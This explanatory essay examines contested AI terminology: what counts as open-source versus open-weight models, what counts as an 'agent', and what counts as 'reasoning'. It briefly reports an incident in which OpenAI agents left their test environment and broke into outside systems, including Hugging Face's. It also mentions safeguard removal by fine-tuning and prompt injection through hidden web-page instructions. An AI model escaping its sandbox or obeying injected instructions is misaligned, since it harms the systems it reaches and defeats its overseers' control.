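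White and colleagues also doubt that standard software licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT suit weights, because they regard weights as data and these licences mostly do not mention data. They worry that a developer could exploit this gap to demand royalties after many people had adopted a model, though they call the question untested.

The Columbia framework came out of a February 2024 meeting where Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, company staff and campaigners. Basdevant and colleagues published the first version that year, and a revised one appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. The framework divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and each of these into smaller parts. The product sits above the model and includes the interface and the operator's standing instructions to the model, while infrastructure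 such as chips and compilers sits below. Documentation, licensing and safeguards can apply to any of these parts.

Basdevant and colleagues linked each part to what people could do if they had it, and deliberately gave no list of requirements. Preference data, which records people's comparisons of a model's answers, shows how the developer shaped its behaviour, while compressed weights let people adapt a model cheaply. The researchers listed fifteen reasons for wanting openness, from reproducing research to avoiding dependence on one supplier. They also distinguished open models from open systems, since someone who builds a chatbot on an open model can add a filter that the model lacks. Mark Surman, a co-author, wrote in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that the framework treats openness as a gradient and prescribes no correct level.

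Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, co-wrote the 2024 version of the Columbia framework, although their employers disagreed about whether Llama was open source. Both could sign it because it did not define which releases qualify as open source. OSI welcomed it in *Exploring openness in AI* as a contribution to the drafting of its own definition. So the framework is not really a rival to that definition. It is useful for planning a release or finding what is missing from one, but it cannot be used to show that a company has misused a label.

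Apertus 1.5, Large 4 and Ergo, all from 2026, and DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, illustrate where the three schemes differ. R1 is the most useful comparison because DeepSeek published its weights and training methods but not its training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1 received a Class III rating.

| Model | OSI's definition | Model Openness Framework | Columbia framework |
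|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Probably passes | Class II or I, depending on its documents and saved weights | Data, code and weights all open |
| DeepSeek R1 | Fails, for lack of data information | Class III | Weights open, methods described, data closed |
| Mistral Large 4 | Fails, on its licence and missing parts | No class, because of the licence | Weights open except to some hosting companies |
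| Amazon Ergo | Almost certainly fails | Probably no class | Weights open on Amazon's own terms |

Apart from R1's rating, these are estimates based on what the developers released. KIberblick describes Large 4's licence as an adapted version of the MIT licence, the kind of modification that White and colleagues exclude. Mistral also had not yet published its full technical report when it released the weights. Ergo comes under a licence that Amazon named after the model. OSI is very unlikely to have approved it within days, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) listed the licence among the model's tradeoffs.

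OSI and the Model Openness Framework disagree only about R1, whose makers used a standard licence but withheld the data. Only the Columbia framework distinguishes Large 4 from a model nobody can download, which is the distinction that matters most to a company choosing a model to run on its own servers.

### What is wrong with the Llama licence

OSI announced in July 2023 that the Llama 2 licence was not open source, but Meta kept describing its models that way. Four of the terms Meta has used in successive versions of its licence conflict with the Open Source Definition of 1998.

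The first requires a company to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the version. The fifth clause of the Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups. In practice the term shuts out a handful of Meta's competitors. A start-up that later grows past 700 million users is unaffected, because the count is fixed at the release date.

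Second, Meta's acceptable use policy bans military work, among other things. Clause 6 rules out any such restriction. The bans may also achieve little. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite the licence.

Third, Meta at first barred people from using Llama's output to improve other language models. It has allowed this since version 3.1, released in 2024, but anyone who distributes a model trained on that output must put "Llama" at the start of the model's name.

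The fourth term withholds all rights to some models from individuals who live in the European Union and companies based there. It covers the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 and all the Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text. A German university, for example, could not lawfully fine-tune a Llama 4 model, even though Meta called it open source. Europeans may still use products that others build on these models. Toscano suggests that Meta was reacting to new regulations, though he isn't sure.

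Other companies have copied parts of this. According to Toscano, one licence for Alibaba's Qwen models restricts products with more than 100 million active users. DeepSeek and Grok licences have linked to acceptable-use policies that the developer can change, so a use permitted today may be prohibited next year.

### What the label earns

Meta had reasons to want outside developers to use its models, as well as to want praise. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying of Llama that "the more people who are using it, the more the flywheel will spin". When outsiders write tools for a model and find faults in it, the company that made it benefits. In a leaked memo, a Google employee drew the same lesson from Meta's success and urged Google to own the ecosystem where such work takes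 place.

Developers mostly want the weights, though, and would probably use them whatever the company called them. Toscano found that more models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, build on Qwen than on any other family, despite its restrictive licence. The label has more influence on people who do not read licences, including journalists, ministers and many buyers. Smith and colleagues describe the reward as a reputation for transparency that a company can earn by releasing a few selected parts.

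The European Union's AI Act offers a more definite reward, exemption from documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it requires a separate commercial licence, restricts use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, or sets limits that take effect above a certain number of users, as Meta's 700 million rule does. A supplier also loses the exemption if it charges for access to the model or requires people to buy its support services before they can use it. It may ask to be credited and may sell optional services.

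The exemption does not require developers to release training code, or any information about training data beyond the summary that every supplier must provide. A developer that released a model today on R1's terms, with weights under the MIT licence and a paper on its methods, could therefore qualify while falling far short of OSI's definition. The Commission might also accept a licence like BLOOM's, which OSI rejects, if it found the restrictions on use narrow enough.

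Since August 2026, suppliers that wrongly rely on the exemption have risked a fine, so they have reason to check the licence carefully. The exemption's benefit is limited because it doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which include most of the famous ones. Suppliers of mid-sized models gain the most, particularly if they have no office in the EU. The Commission looks at a model's licence, so advertising the model as "open source" doesn't by itself qualify it for the exemption. The Act gives companies a reason to choose a standard licence but very little reason to publish their data.

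### Counting openwashing

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, have done the most systematic work on openwashing. In 2023, with Alianda Lopez, they assessed chatbots and similar models against thirteen criteria. According to Basdevant and colleagues, the assessors recorded whether each project was open, partly open or closed on each criterion, such as source code, training data, weights, licence or peer-reviewed papers. They treated the data and weights from the later stage of training, when human feedback shapes a model's answers, as separate items.

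Liesenfeld and Dingemanse repeated the exercise in 2024 with fourteen criteria and more than 45 systems, including some that generate images. They found that many models advertised as open source were open-weight at best, and that suppliers most often withheld information about training data. They also warned against judging openness by one feature, such as the licence, which the AI Act comes close to doing.

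The assessments do not give a single figure for how common openwashing is, because they rate each system on several criteria instead of classifying it as open or not. They also include criteria that matter to scientists but that most companies building on a model would ignore, such as peer-reviewed papers. But the main finding has held up. O'Grady's 2026 survey of 40 models with downloadable weights found that none met even a standard that does not require publishing data.

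Toscano searched Hugging Face for models tagged "open" or "open source" and examined about 20,000 of them. He reported that about half had no licence in one place and nearly 60 percent in another. About 23 percent used Apache 2.0, the most common OSI-approved licence. He took his sample to be a tenth of the site, but Linåker and colleagues put the total at almost two million models, which would make it nearer 1 percent. His search also picked up irrelevant models. White and colleagues cite a study of the whole site, which found that 65 percent of models and 72 percent of datasets had no licence.

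A model without a licence gives users no clear right to do anything with it, however it is tagged. Most of these developers are probably careless rather than deceitful, though Toscano said he could not tell which. White and colleagues found that some people fine-tune a model that has a restrictive licence and then publish the result under Apache 2.0, which they have no right to do. Someone who downloads it could break the original terms without seeing them. Campaigns against openwashing concentrate on a few large companies, but better licence checks on Hugging Face would probably correct more wrong labels. Toscano recommends that the site require developers to choose a licence when they upload a model.

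### What users of open models care about

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied how people who run these models understand openness, using posts from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum whose members run models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts into topics, and closely read a sample of the most discussed ones. In that sample, 55 posts concerned openness and adoption and 79 concerned development, which makes 134, though the paper elsewhere gives the total as 124.

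Some members, whom Lee and colleagues call purists, wanted to protect the established meaning of "open source" but disagreed about what it was. One group thought that anyone should be able to rebuild the model, which requires the data, the training code and the weights. Another group compared weights to the icons in a computer program. They argued that traditional open source licences have never required developers to open such files as long as users can substitute their own, so open inference code is enough. On that view, a company could keep its weights secret and still call its system open source.

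The members whom the researchers call pragmatists cared about what a release let them do. One called a language model's source "economically useless" because hardly anyone could afford to retrain the model. Others pointed out that limits like Meta's 700-million-user threshold would never affect them, and some thought critics should be more grateful for what Meta had given away.

They used open models mostly because they wanted control. One member complained that a company had changed its online model without notice and broken their work. Another used a model in therapy and could not send patients' words to an outside firm. A third calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Many also wanted models that refused fewer requests. They put up with difficult installation and generally weaker performance,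 and running models at home did not always save money. One member calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with using OpenAI's models.

Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should use the charge of openwashing more precisely, since these users knew exactly what was missing from the models and chose them anyway. This is convincing for r/LocalLLaMA, whose members are unusually well informed, but a buyer in a hospital or a ministry may not know that anything is missing. The study also cannot show how common each view was, since the researchers chose the busiest threads, one person did all the coding, and they did not count purists and pragmatists. The posts end in January 2025, long before Large 4 and Ergo.

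### Why "open weight" is gaining ground

OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) records a shift in language from "open source" to "open weight" and "AI openness". The announcements of Ergo and Large 4 fit that pattern. Amazon compares Ergo with six other models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Large 4, and puts them all in one "open-weights" category despite their different licences.

The change is far from complete. The web address of Mistral's announcement ends in "oss", the usual abbreviation for open source software, and at least one headline called Large 4 open source weeks before the weights were available. OpenUK tries to avoid the phrase "open source AI", but it uses the heading "China now leads open source AI" for a passage on DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

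OSI can claim some of the credit for companies' use of "open weights". It has objected to Meta's use of "open source" since 2023, and its distinction between open source and open weights gives companies an accurate phrase to use instead. But Mistral announced Mixtral as a model with "open weights" in December 2023, nearly a year before OSI finished its AI definition. Meta, the main target of OSI's criticism, was also slow to change its language.

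Legal risk is a weaker explanation. A company that claims the EU exemption has to satisfy the Commission that its licence qualifies, whatever it calls the model, and the largest models are not eligible. Some company lawyers may still prefer to avoid a phrase that appears in an Act with heavy fines.

Licensing explains part of the change. Amazon and Mistral wrote their own licences, and Mistral wants hosting companies to pay, so "open source" would have invited an argument they were likely to lose. But Mistral released Mixtral under the Apache 2.0 licence, and OpenAI did the same with two models in August 2025. OpenAI called its models open-weight too, even though it named them "gpt-oss". Both companies had used an OSI-approved licence and still chose the narrower phrase, perhaps because they had not published their training data.

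Policy arguments probably did more. Governments worry about weights because nobody can recall them once downloaded, and because users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues chose "open-weight" over "open source" partly for this reason, and the OECD's *AI openness* also sets "open source" aside as a poor fit for AI.

The argument became urgent in July 2026. According to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026), OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. The site's staff could not deal with the intrusion using closed American models, so they turned to a Chinese open-weight one. On 24 July dozens of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking the US government not to rush into restrictions. They were defending the right to publish weights, so they had no need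 to mention training data. Amazon gave a similar reason for Ergo, writing that its customers had said open weights put them in control of their AI.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, propose "open spectrum AI" for any system that is to some extent free and publicly available. The term avoids false claims of openness, but it would apply to both Apertus and Large 4. "Open weight" may also be too broad for some purposes. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face in 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. They limited their proposals to "open-weight advanced AI" because a rule meant for the largest models would make little sense for the smallest.

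## What counts as an agent

Nobody maintains a definition of "agent" the way the Open Source Initiative does for open source software. Researchers, programmers and sales staff each adopted the word for their own purposes, and often use it in the same conversation without noticing that they mean different things.

### Agents in research

The widest sense of "agent" comes from textbooks. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on. The programmer Simon Willison's running collection of definitions, *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, quotes a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth that lists thermostats as agents, along with worms, dogs,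 airplanes, companies and countries.

Russell and Norvig knew their definition of an agent was broad. They wrote that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when someone types 2 + 2, but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They meant the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. It works well for that purpose, because a student can ask what a thermostat, a chess program and a robot can each sense and do, but it doesn't help someone decide which software to buy.

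Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings drew a narrower line in *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, a survey that they published in 1995. Under their weak notion, an agent has four properties:

- autonomy: it works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state
- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents or with people
- reactivity: it responds in good time to changes around it
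- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals

Their strong notion also requires designers to describe or build the system using concepts people normally apply to each other, such as belief, intention and obligation. A calendar program of this kind might store beliefs about when its owner is free and an intention to arrange a meeting by Friday.

One problem with the strong notion is that almost anything can be described as having mental states such as beliefs. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which one could call a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. That description is coherent, but the wiring is enough to explain everything the switch does.

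Wooldridge reported a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" was as embarrassing for their field as "what is intelligence?" was for AI as a whole. He thought disagreement over the definition might not matter as long as people were building useful things. But he warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term, misused in ways that confused researchers.

Outside universities the idea was even looser. In a 1984 interview, Steve Jobs predicted that computers would become agents that began to anticipate what the user wanted, as if there were a little person inside the box. He expected this to mature by the early 1990s.

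### A model that runs tools in a loop

Programmers who build on large language models (LLMs) now usually mean something much more specific by "agent". Willison (2025) gives this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." For example, someone might ask a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests.

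1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The tools might let it read a file, edit a file or run the tests.
2. The model writes either a tool call or an answer to the user. Here it asks to run the tests.
3. The harness runs them and adds the output, including the error message, to the text that the model has already received.
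4. The model processes this longer text and writes its next output. It may ask to open the file that the error message mentions, then to change a line, then to run the tests again.
5. The loop ends when the model answers without asking for a tool, or when the harness cuts it off, for example after a fixed number of rounds.

In a December 2024 guide, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguished agents from "workflows". In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps, so that, for example, one call to a model drafts a document and a second call translates it. In an agent, the model directs its own process, including which files to open. The guide uses "augmented LLM" for a model that merely has tools attached, but other developers call that an agent too. The documentation of PydanticAI, a programming library released the same month,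 described an agent as a container for instructions, tools and an output format. By that description, the container would count as an agent even before it had run.

Some people insist that an agent needs memory. Willison answers that the loop already provides short-term memory, since the earlier steps stay in the text the model receives, and that developers can add long-term memory as another tool. He also considered requiring that a user set the goal, but decided against it because models now set goals for other models. In Anthropic's Research feature, for example, a lead agent typically starts three to five "sub-agents" that search in parallel.

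The word "goal" means less here than it did for Wooldridge and Jennings. Willison includes it to show that the loop has a stopping condition. He says that people have agency in a fuller sense, since they form their own goals and answer for what they do, and that AI agents do neither. One advantage of this limited meaning is that a programmer can settle whether a product is an agent by reading its code, but a customer who cannot see the code has to infer the loop from how the product behaves.

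### What companies mean by it

Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, compared the definitions that leading companies publish. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* sorts them by seven features:

- autonomy
- reliance on a large language model
- learning from feedback
- memory
- planning, meaning that the system breaks a request into smaller tasks
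- collaboration with people or other software
- perception of its surroundings

Autonomy was the only feature that every definition required, and the companies disagreed about what it involved. IBM and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describe a range from simple agents that follow strict rules to agents that change their behaviour after seeing results. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but the consulting firm McKinsey says that anyone who has used a customer service chatbot, or asked a model for a sonnet, has probably met "a rudimentary version of AI agents". Oddly, under IBM's definition a program that follows a few fixed rules can be an agent, while a chatbot that writes sonnets cannot.

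The comparison covers what companies write about agents in general, which may differ from what they sell. A definition may also omit a feature only because nobody thought to mention it. But careless drafting is unlikely to explain all the variation, since a single company can contradict itself. Slashdot's *'No One Knows What the Hell an AI Agent Is'*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that an OpenAI blog post in March 2025 defined agents as automated systems that accomplish tasks independently, while the company's developer documentation defined them as language models with instructions and tools. Only the second definition mentions a language model, and only the first mentions independence. In July 2025, OpenAI gave the name "ChatGPT agent" to a feature that operates a web browser.

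Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.ai, told TechCrunch that "agent" had a technical meaning until about a year earlier, when marketers and a few big companies took it over. Marketers have made the confusion worse, but researchers had not agreed on a meaning either, and Wooldridge's complaint is thirty years older than Ng's.

Executives often use "agent" to mean a substitute for an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that agents would "join the workforce", and Marc Benioff of Salesforce wanted his company to become the leading provider of "digital labor". This is Willison's least favourite definition, because a company cannot hold software to account. The definition suits sellers because a customer who thinks of the product as an employee may compare its price with a salary. A seller can encourage that comparison and later say it only meant software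 that uses tools, which would be strategic polysemy.

CSIS worries most about military buyers. If a procurement document asks for "agentic capabilities" and says no more, vendors can satisfy it with products that have almost nothing in common. Vendors can also gain by avoiding the word, because a powerful system sold as a simple assistant may escape scrutiny. CSIS therefore wants the US government to classify systems by asking questions about their use:

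- Where does the system sit in the organisation's decisions? It might generate options, pass on information or carry decisions out.
- What can it start by itself, and what needs a person's approval?
- Does it work in a team with people or with other AI systems?
- Who is responsible when it acts?
- How did earlier choices about design and workflow shape its outputs?
- Which human routines does it disrupt, and how?

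These questions distinguish between systems that share the label. A coding model that proposes changes for an engineer to approve would get a different answer to the second question than the same model installing its own changes in a live payment system, although both run tools in a loop. But CSIS provides no levels or categories for the answers, so agencies would have to invent them. It also wants vendors to fill in "agent capability sheets", though a vendor can't know which routines its product will disrupt at a particular headquarters. The scheme would apply to every system labelled agentic "or deployed with agent-like features", so an official would have to decide what is agent-like. CSIS wants the answers to determine how each system is tested, so if the official wrongly left out a highly autonomous system that interacts with critical ones, that system could miss the rigorous scenario-based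 testing that CSIS recommends.

### Agent washing and Gartner's 130 vendors

In a June 2025 press release, the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) described "agent washing" as the rebranding of existing products, such as AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, "without substantial agentic capabilities". Robotic process automation is office software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes, such as copying figures from invoices into an accounting program. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were real. Even if "thousands" meant only two thousand, more than nine in ten would have been mislabelling their products.

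Gartner gives the estimate in one sentence of the release, without naming the vendors, saying how many it examined or explaining what a vendor had to show. It refers its clients to a separate report on avoiding failed projects. For a poll in the same release on how much organisations were investing in agents, Gartner did say that it had asked 3,412 people attending a webinar.

In the release, Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said that current models lacked the maturity and agency to achieve complex business goals autonomously. If Gartner had required that ability for a vendor to count as "real", it should have found close to zero, so it must have used a lower standard. Under Willison's definition, it might have found far more than 130, since a vendor could qualify by letting its chatbot search a database, read the results and search again.

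Repetition made the number look more certain. ITPro, a trade publication, presented it as a study's finding that just 130 real agentic AI products existed. The original number counted vendors, and a vendor may sell one genuine agent and a dozen relabelled chatbots, so the number of products could be very different.

Gartner may still have been right about the practice. It earns money by advising companies that are confused about technology, which gives it a reason to stress the confusion, but sellers had an equally plain reason to rename their chatbots. A year later, Gartner (2026) repeated the warning about software for planning supply chains, without a new count but with specific abilities for buyers to check. It found that many products on sale could not independently reorder objectives, negotiate trade-offs or change how they carried out a plan, and said that vendors promising fully autonomous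 planning before 2027 were overstating what was possible. Sellers' claims about these abilities are specific enough to test, and a seller who makes them falsely may have to answer to securities or consumer-protection authorities as well as to customers.

### Regulators and legislators

The AI Act does not define "AI agent", but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* argues that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover agents. An agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface, which makes it an AI system. It therefore falls under the Act's ban on harmful manipulation and, since 2 August 2026, under the transparency rules if it is meant to interact with people or generate content. The requirements for high-risk systems will take effect in December 2027 and August 2028.

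Under this approach, renaming a product neither removes nor creates duties. A model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can still be decisive when the Commission judges whether the model poses systemic risk. The drawback is that the Act has no rules specifically for software that spends money or changes records on someone's behalf. The Commission describes its thinking as preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

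The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model combined with "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excludes chatbots and systems that look up documents before answering if they are not set up to act autonomously. These criteria only set the scope of the consultation and are not binding.

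NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Much of this work can proceed without an agreed definition of "agent". For example, a protocol specifies what messages two programs exchange, and it works whether or not both programs count as agents.

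State legislators have had more trouble. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which tracked 210 bills, lists uncertainty over definitions as a core challenge and agentic AI as an emerging question. California came close to writing a definition into law in 2026 with SB 1106. The bill was still a measure on data brokers when the Senate voted 39–0 for it on 19 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026). The text on agents replaced that version in June.

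The June draft applied only to "stochastic" AI, meaning systems whose output involves chance. It also required a system to be capable of three things at once:

- working towards multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them up or delegating them
- carrying out actions, such as running code or making purchases
- reaching beyond its own network or command line, or the user's

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit that supported the bill on condition that legislators changed the definition, objected that it would exclude a system that could act autonomously and use outside services but lacked the third ability. The Center also argued that a law tied to randomness would miss agents built in other ways. *SB 1106* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, agreed that the draft was "neither simple nor broad".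 It argued that a statute should describe what a system does rather than how it works, because techniques change and legislators find it easier to narrow a broad definition later than to widen a narrow one. California's 2024 definition of AI already appeared in thirteen sections of its codes.

The Center's own proposal was also flawed. It covered only systems "with multiple coordinated AI agents", so it would have excluded a single agent that spent all night rewriting a company's software. The wording reflects a distinction that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had drawn in February 2026. The OECD describes an AI agent as using tools to pursue goals with some autonomy, while "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents working over long periods. NIST treats the two terms as synonyms. Anthropic's guide instead uses "agentic systems" as the wider term, covering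 both agents and workflows.

The committee adopted a different text from the bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon. This July version defines agentic AI as AI that can take on an abstract or multi-step goal and divide up or delegate the work on its own. It adjusts its behaviour according to results without waiting for the user's instruction or consent, and it can act in the world, for example by running code, using external tools or making purchases. The definition excludes a system that "only responds to direct prompts" and also lacks network and command-line access. The main definition ends with "or operating outside its own" and a full stop, so a noun seems to be missing. The Assembly printed the bill in that form on 2 July (GovBuddy, *SB 1106*, 2026).

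The bill went no further after the Assembly's Appropriations Committee held it on 13 August, near the end of the two-year session, when held bills rarely recover. The Center had told legislators that the bill would be the first federal or state law to define agentic AI. Other legislatures have regulated by function instead. Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law, which the governor signed in May 2026, is titled "Automated Decision-Making Technology", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

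### Five systems under five definitions

The table applies the definitions to typical products. The support bot chooses from prewritten replies, and the office software is the invoice-copying kind that Gartner had in mind.

| System | Russell and Norvig | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Tools in a loop | NIST's 2026 notice | California's July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No, it takes no initiative | No | No | No |
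| Scripted support bot | Yes | No, it takes no initiative | No | No | No |
| Chat assistant that searches the web | Yes | Arguable | Yes, if it can search again after reading the results | Outside the scope if it only reads | Arguably yes |
| Office automation software | Yes | No, it repeats fixed steps | No | No | No |
| Coding system that works for hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat and the scripted bot do not count as agents under California's definition because they are not "artificial intelligence," which state law limits to systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The textbook definition counts every example as an agent, and the other definitions disagree only about the chat assistant.

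Being an agent and being risky are different things. The office software can pay the wrong supplier a thousand times overnight, while an assistant that only reads web pages cannot pay anyone. NIST left such office software out because it was asking about dangers that come from the models themselves. For example, hidden instructions in a web page can hijack a model that reads them, but not a program that repeats fixed clicks.

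### Whether engineers settled the meaning themselves

In September 2025 Willison claimed that people who build with language models had agreed on a definition of "agent" without any authority issuing one. He had previously collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter and used an AI model to sort them into thirteen groups, and only six weeks earlier he had called the term "infuriatingly vague". Now he found that he could say "agent" to other builders without explaining it. He limited the claim to them and expected everyone else to keep using the word for things like travel agents and replacement staff.

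Willison's evidence is mostly his own experience of conversations over a few weeks, so it can't show how many builders agree. Some of the examples he collected do support the definition. At an Anthropic conference in May 2025, after many talks that used the word without defining it, Hannah Moran told a workshop that agents are "models using tools in a loop". Mistral described agents in grander terms that month, but Willison judged that in practice it meant instructions and a set of tools running in a loop. OpenAI's developer kit also fitted the definition, although its executives described agents differently.

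The agreement also makes sense because the main suppliers had built tool calls into their models' programming interfaces, so programmers at rival firms were writing much the same loop and needed a name for it. No authority imposed the definition, though it surely helped that a company as prominent as Anthropic kept repeating it.

The agreement did not spread far. In October 2025 OpenAI's press pack for its developer conference still defined an agent as a system that does work independently on a user's behalf. The same month, just after Willison had accepted 2025 as the "year of agents", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said it would more likely be a decade. Karpathy had in mind something like an employee or intern, who learns continually and remembers what people say. Willison pointed out the difference and agreed that human replacements of that kind were not coming in 2025. If they stop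 using the word "agent", which is Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute, most of the disagreement disappears. A factual disagreement may remain, because Karpathy had found coding agents unhelpful on an unusual project of his own, while Willison thought they were already very good.

In 2026 Willison was still spelling out his definition when he wrote for a wider audience. He had also added a complaint by Boris Mann, who thinks that boasting of "11 AI agents" is as meaningless as boasting of 11 spreadsheets. The loop describes what an agent is, but it gives people no sensible way to count agents when one request can start five and end them a minute later.

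A more serious objection is that ordinary chatbots now run tools in a loop. When someone asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to recommend a restaurant, the chatbot may search, read several pages and search again before answering. That fully meets Willison's definition. One could accept this and say that "agent" describes what a system is doing during a task, so that a chatbot is an agent while it searches but not while it answers from its weights alone. This position is consistent and workable for engineers, but it gives up the distinction that buyers care about. It also makes agent washing very easy, because a vendor could add web search to last year's chatbot and truthfully call it an agent.

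The obvious requirements for excluding chatbots also fail. One is length of work. Anthropic found that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and groups of agents about fifteen times as many, but these are averages along a scale, so any cut-off would be arbitrary. NIST's condition, that the system can make lasting changes outside itself, is easier to apply. However, it would exclude Anthropic's Research feature whenever the feature only reads, although nearly every engineer would call it a team of agents. It would also include the restaurant assistant as soon as the assistant could book the table.

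## What counts as reasoning

Programmers can settle whether a product is an agent, in their own sense of the word, by reading its code. That doesn't work for "reasoning", because people disagree about what the code would have to do. Three senses of the word cause most of the confusion:

- In the product sense, a model reasons if its developers trained it to write intermediate text before its final answer.
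- In the problem-solving sense, a model reasons if it reaches correct conclusions on problems that need several steps.
- In the rule-following sense, a model reasons if it gets from each step to the next by correctly applying a rule, such as a rule of arithmetic or logic.

A pocket calculator works out a long sum by exact rules without writing out any steps. A chatbot may write two pages about the same sum and get it wrong. Which of them reasons depends on whether the word means following exact rules or writing out steps before answering.

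### How a product category got its name

The product sense of "reasoning" dates from 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how developers build such models. They first fine-tune a language model on problems with step-by-step solutions written by people, which teaches it the format. Then they use reinforcement learning to reward solutions that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, solutions that another program verifies as correct. Because the model's output becomes part of its input, it can build on a partial result or start again after a mistake.

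Researchers described language models as reasoning before companies released products called "reasoning models". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples into a model's prompt and found that large models then wrote out steps of their own and solved more problems. They called their paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but wrote in its discussion of limitations that imitating human thought processes does not show whether a neural network is actually reasoning, and left that question open. The title is defensible if reasoning means solving problems, but many more people have read it than the qualification. Later papers called models "few-shot" and "zero-shot reasoners". In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025), Bertram Højer of the IT University of Copenhagen complains that "reasoning" has come to describe the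 format of a model's output rather than a logical process.

Computer scientists were giving programs misleading names long before "reasoning" models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 1976 essay in which Drew McDermott mocked researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

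### Reasoning as learned behaviour

Kempt and Lavie think that a good enough imitation of reasoning is a kind of reasoning. People learn much of their reasoning by copying others who do it well, and they often use a shortcut without knowing why it works. So for some kinds of reasoning, understanding and intention are useful but optional. Their test is whether a system can solve problems or produce new information by its own intellectual capacity, which it can show entirely through its behaviour.

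Kempt and Lavie accept that "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 nickname for language models, suited the models of the time, which strung words together by probability without understanding them. But a reasoning model, unlike a parrot, can use its own text to find and correct a mistake. They also cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write intermediate text than when they answer in a single step.

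Felin and Holweg object that a model only relates inputs to outputs, while people use theories about causes to rule out what cannot happen. A model without such theories can't strictly deduce anything. Kempt and Lavie agree that this difference exists and makes models brittle, because one bad step can spoil everything after it. But they reply that most people, most of the time, don't reason like Newton either. They would rather ask whether a model's reasoning reaches a human level than whether it resembles human reasoning.

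This is the best available defence of the industry's usage, but it assumes that the written imitation produces the answer. If a model reaches its answer in some other way and the text plays no part, Kempt and Lavie's defence does not cover the process that produced the answer.

### Saying "inference" instead

Højer would drop the word "reasoning". Most definitions he found come down to thinking about something logically and systematically, and he argues that this does not describe what a language model computes. He treats a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the current context, up to some maximum length, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training fits those probabilities to the training text without requiring logical consistency, so any consistency in the output reflects regularities in that text.

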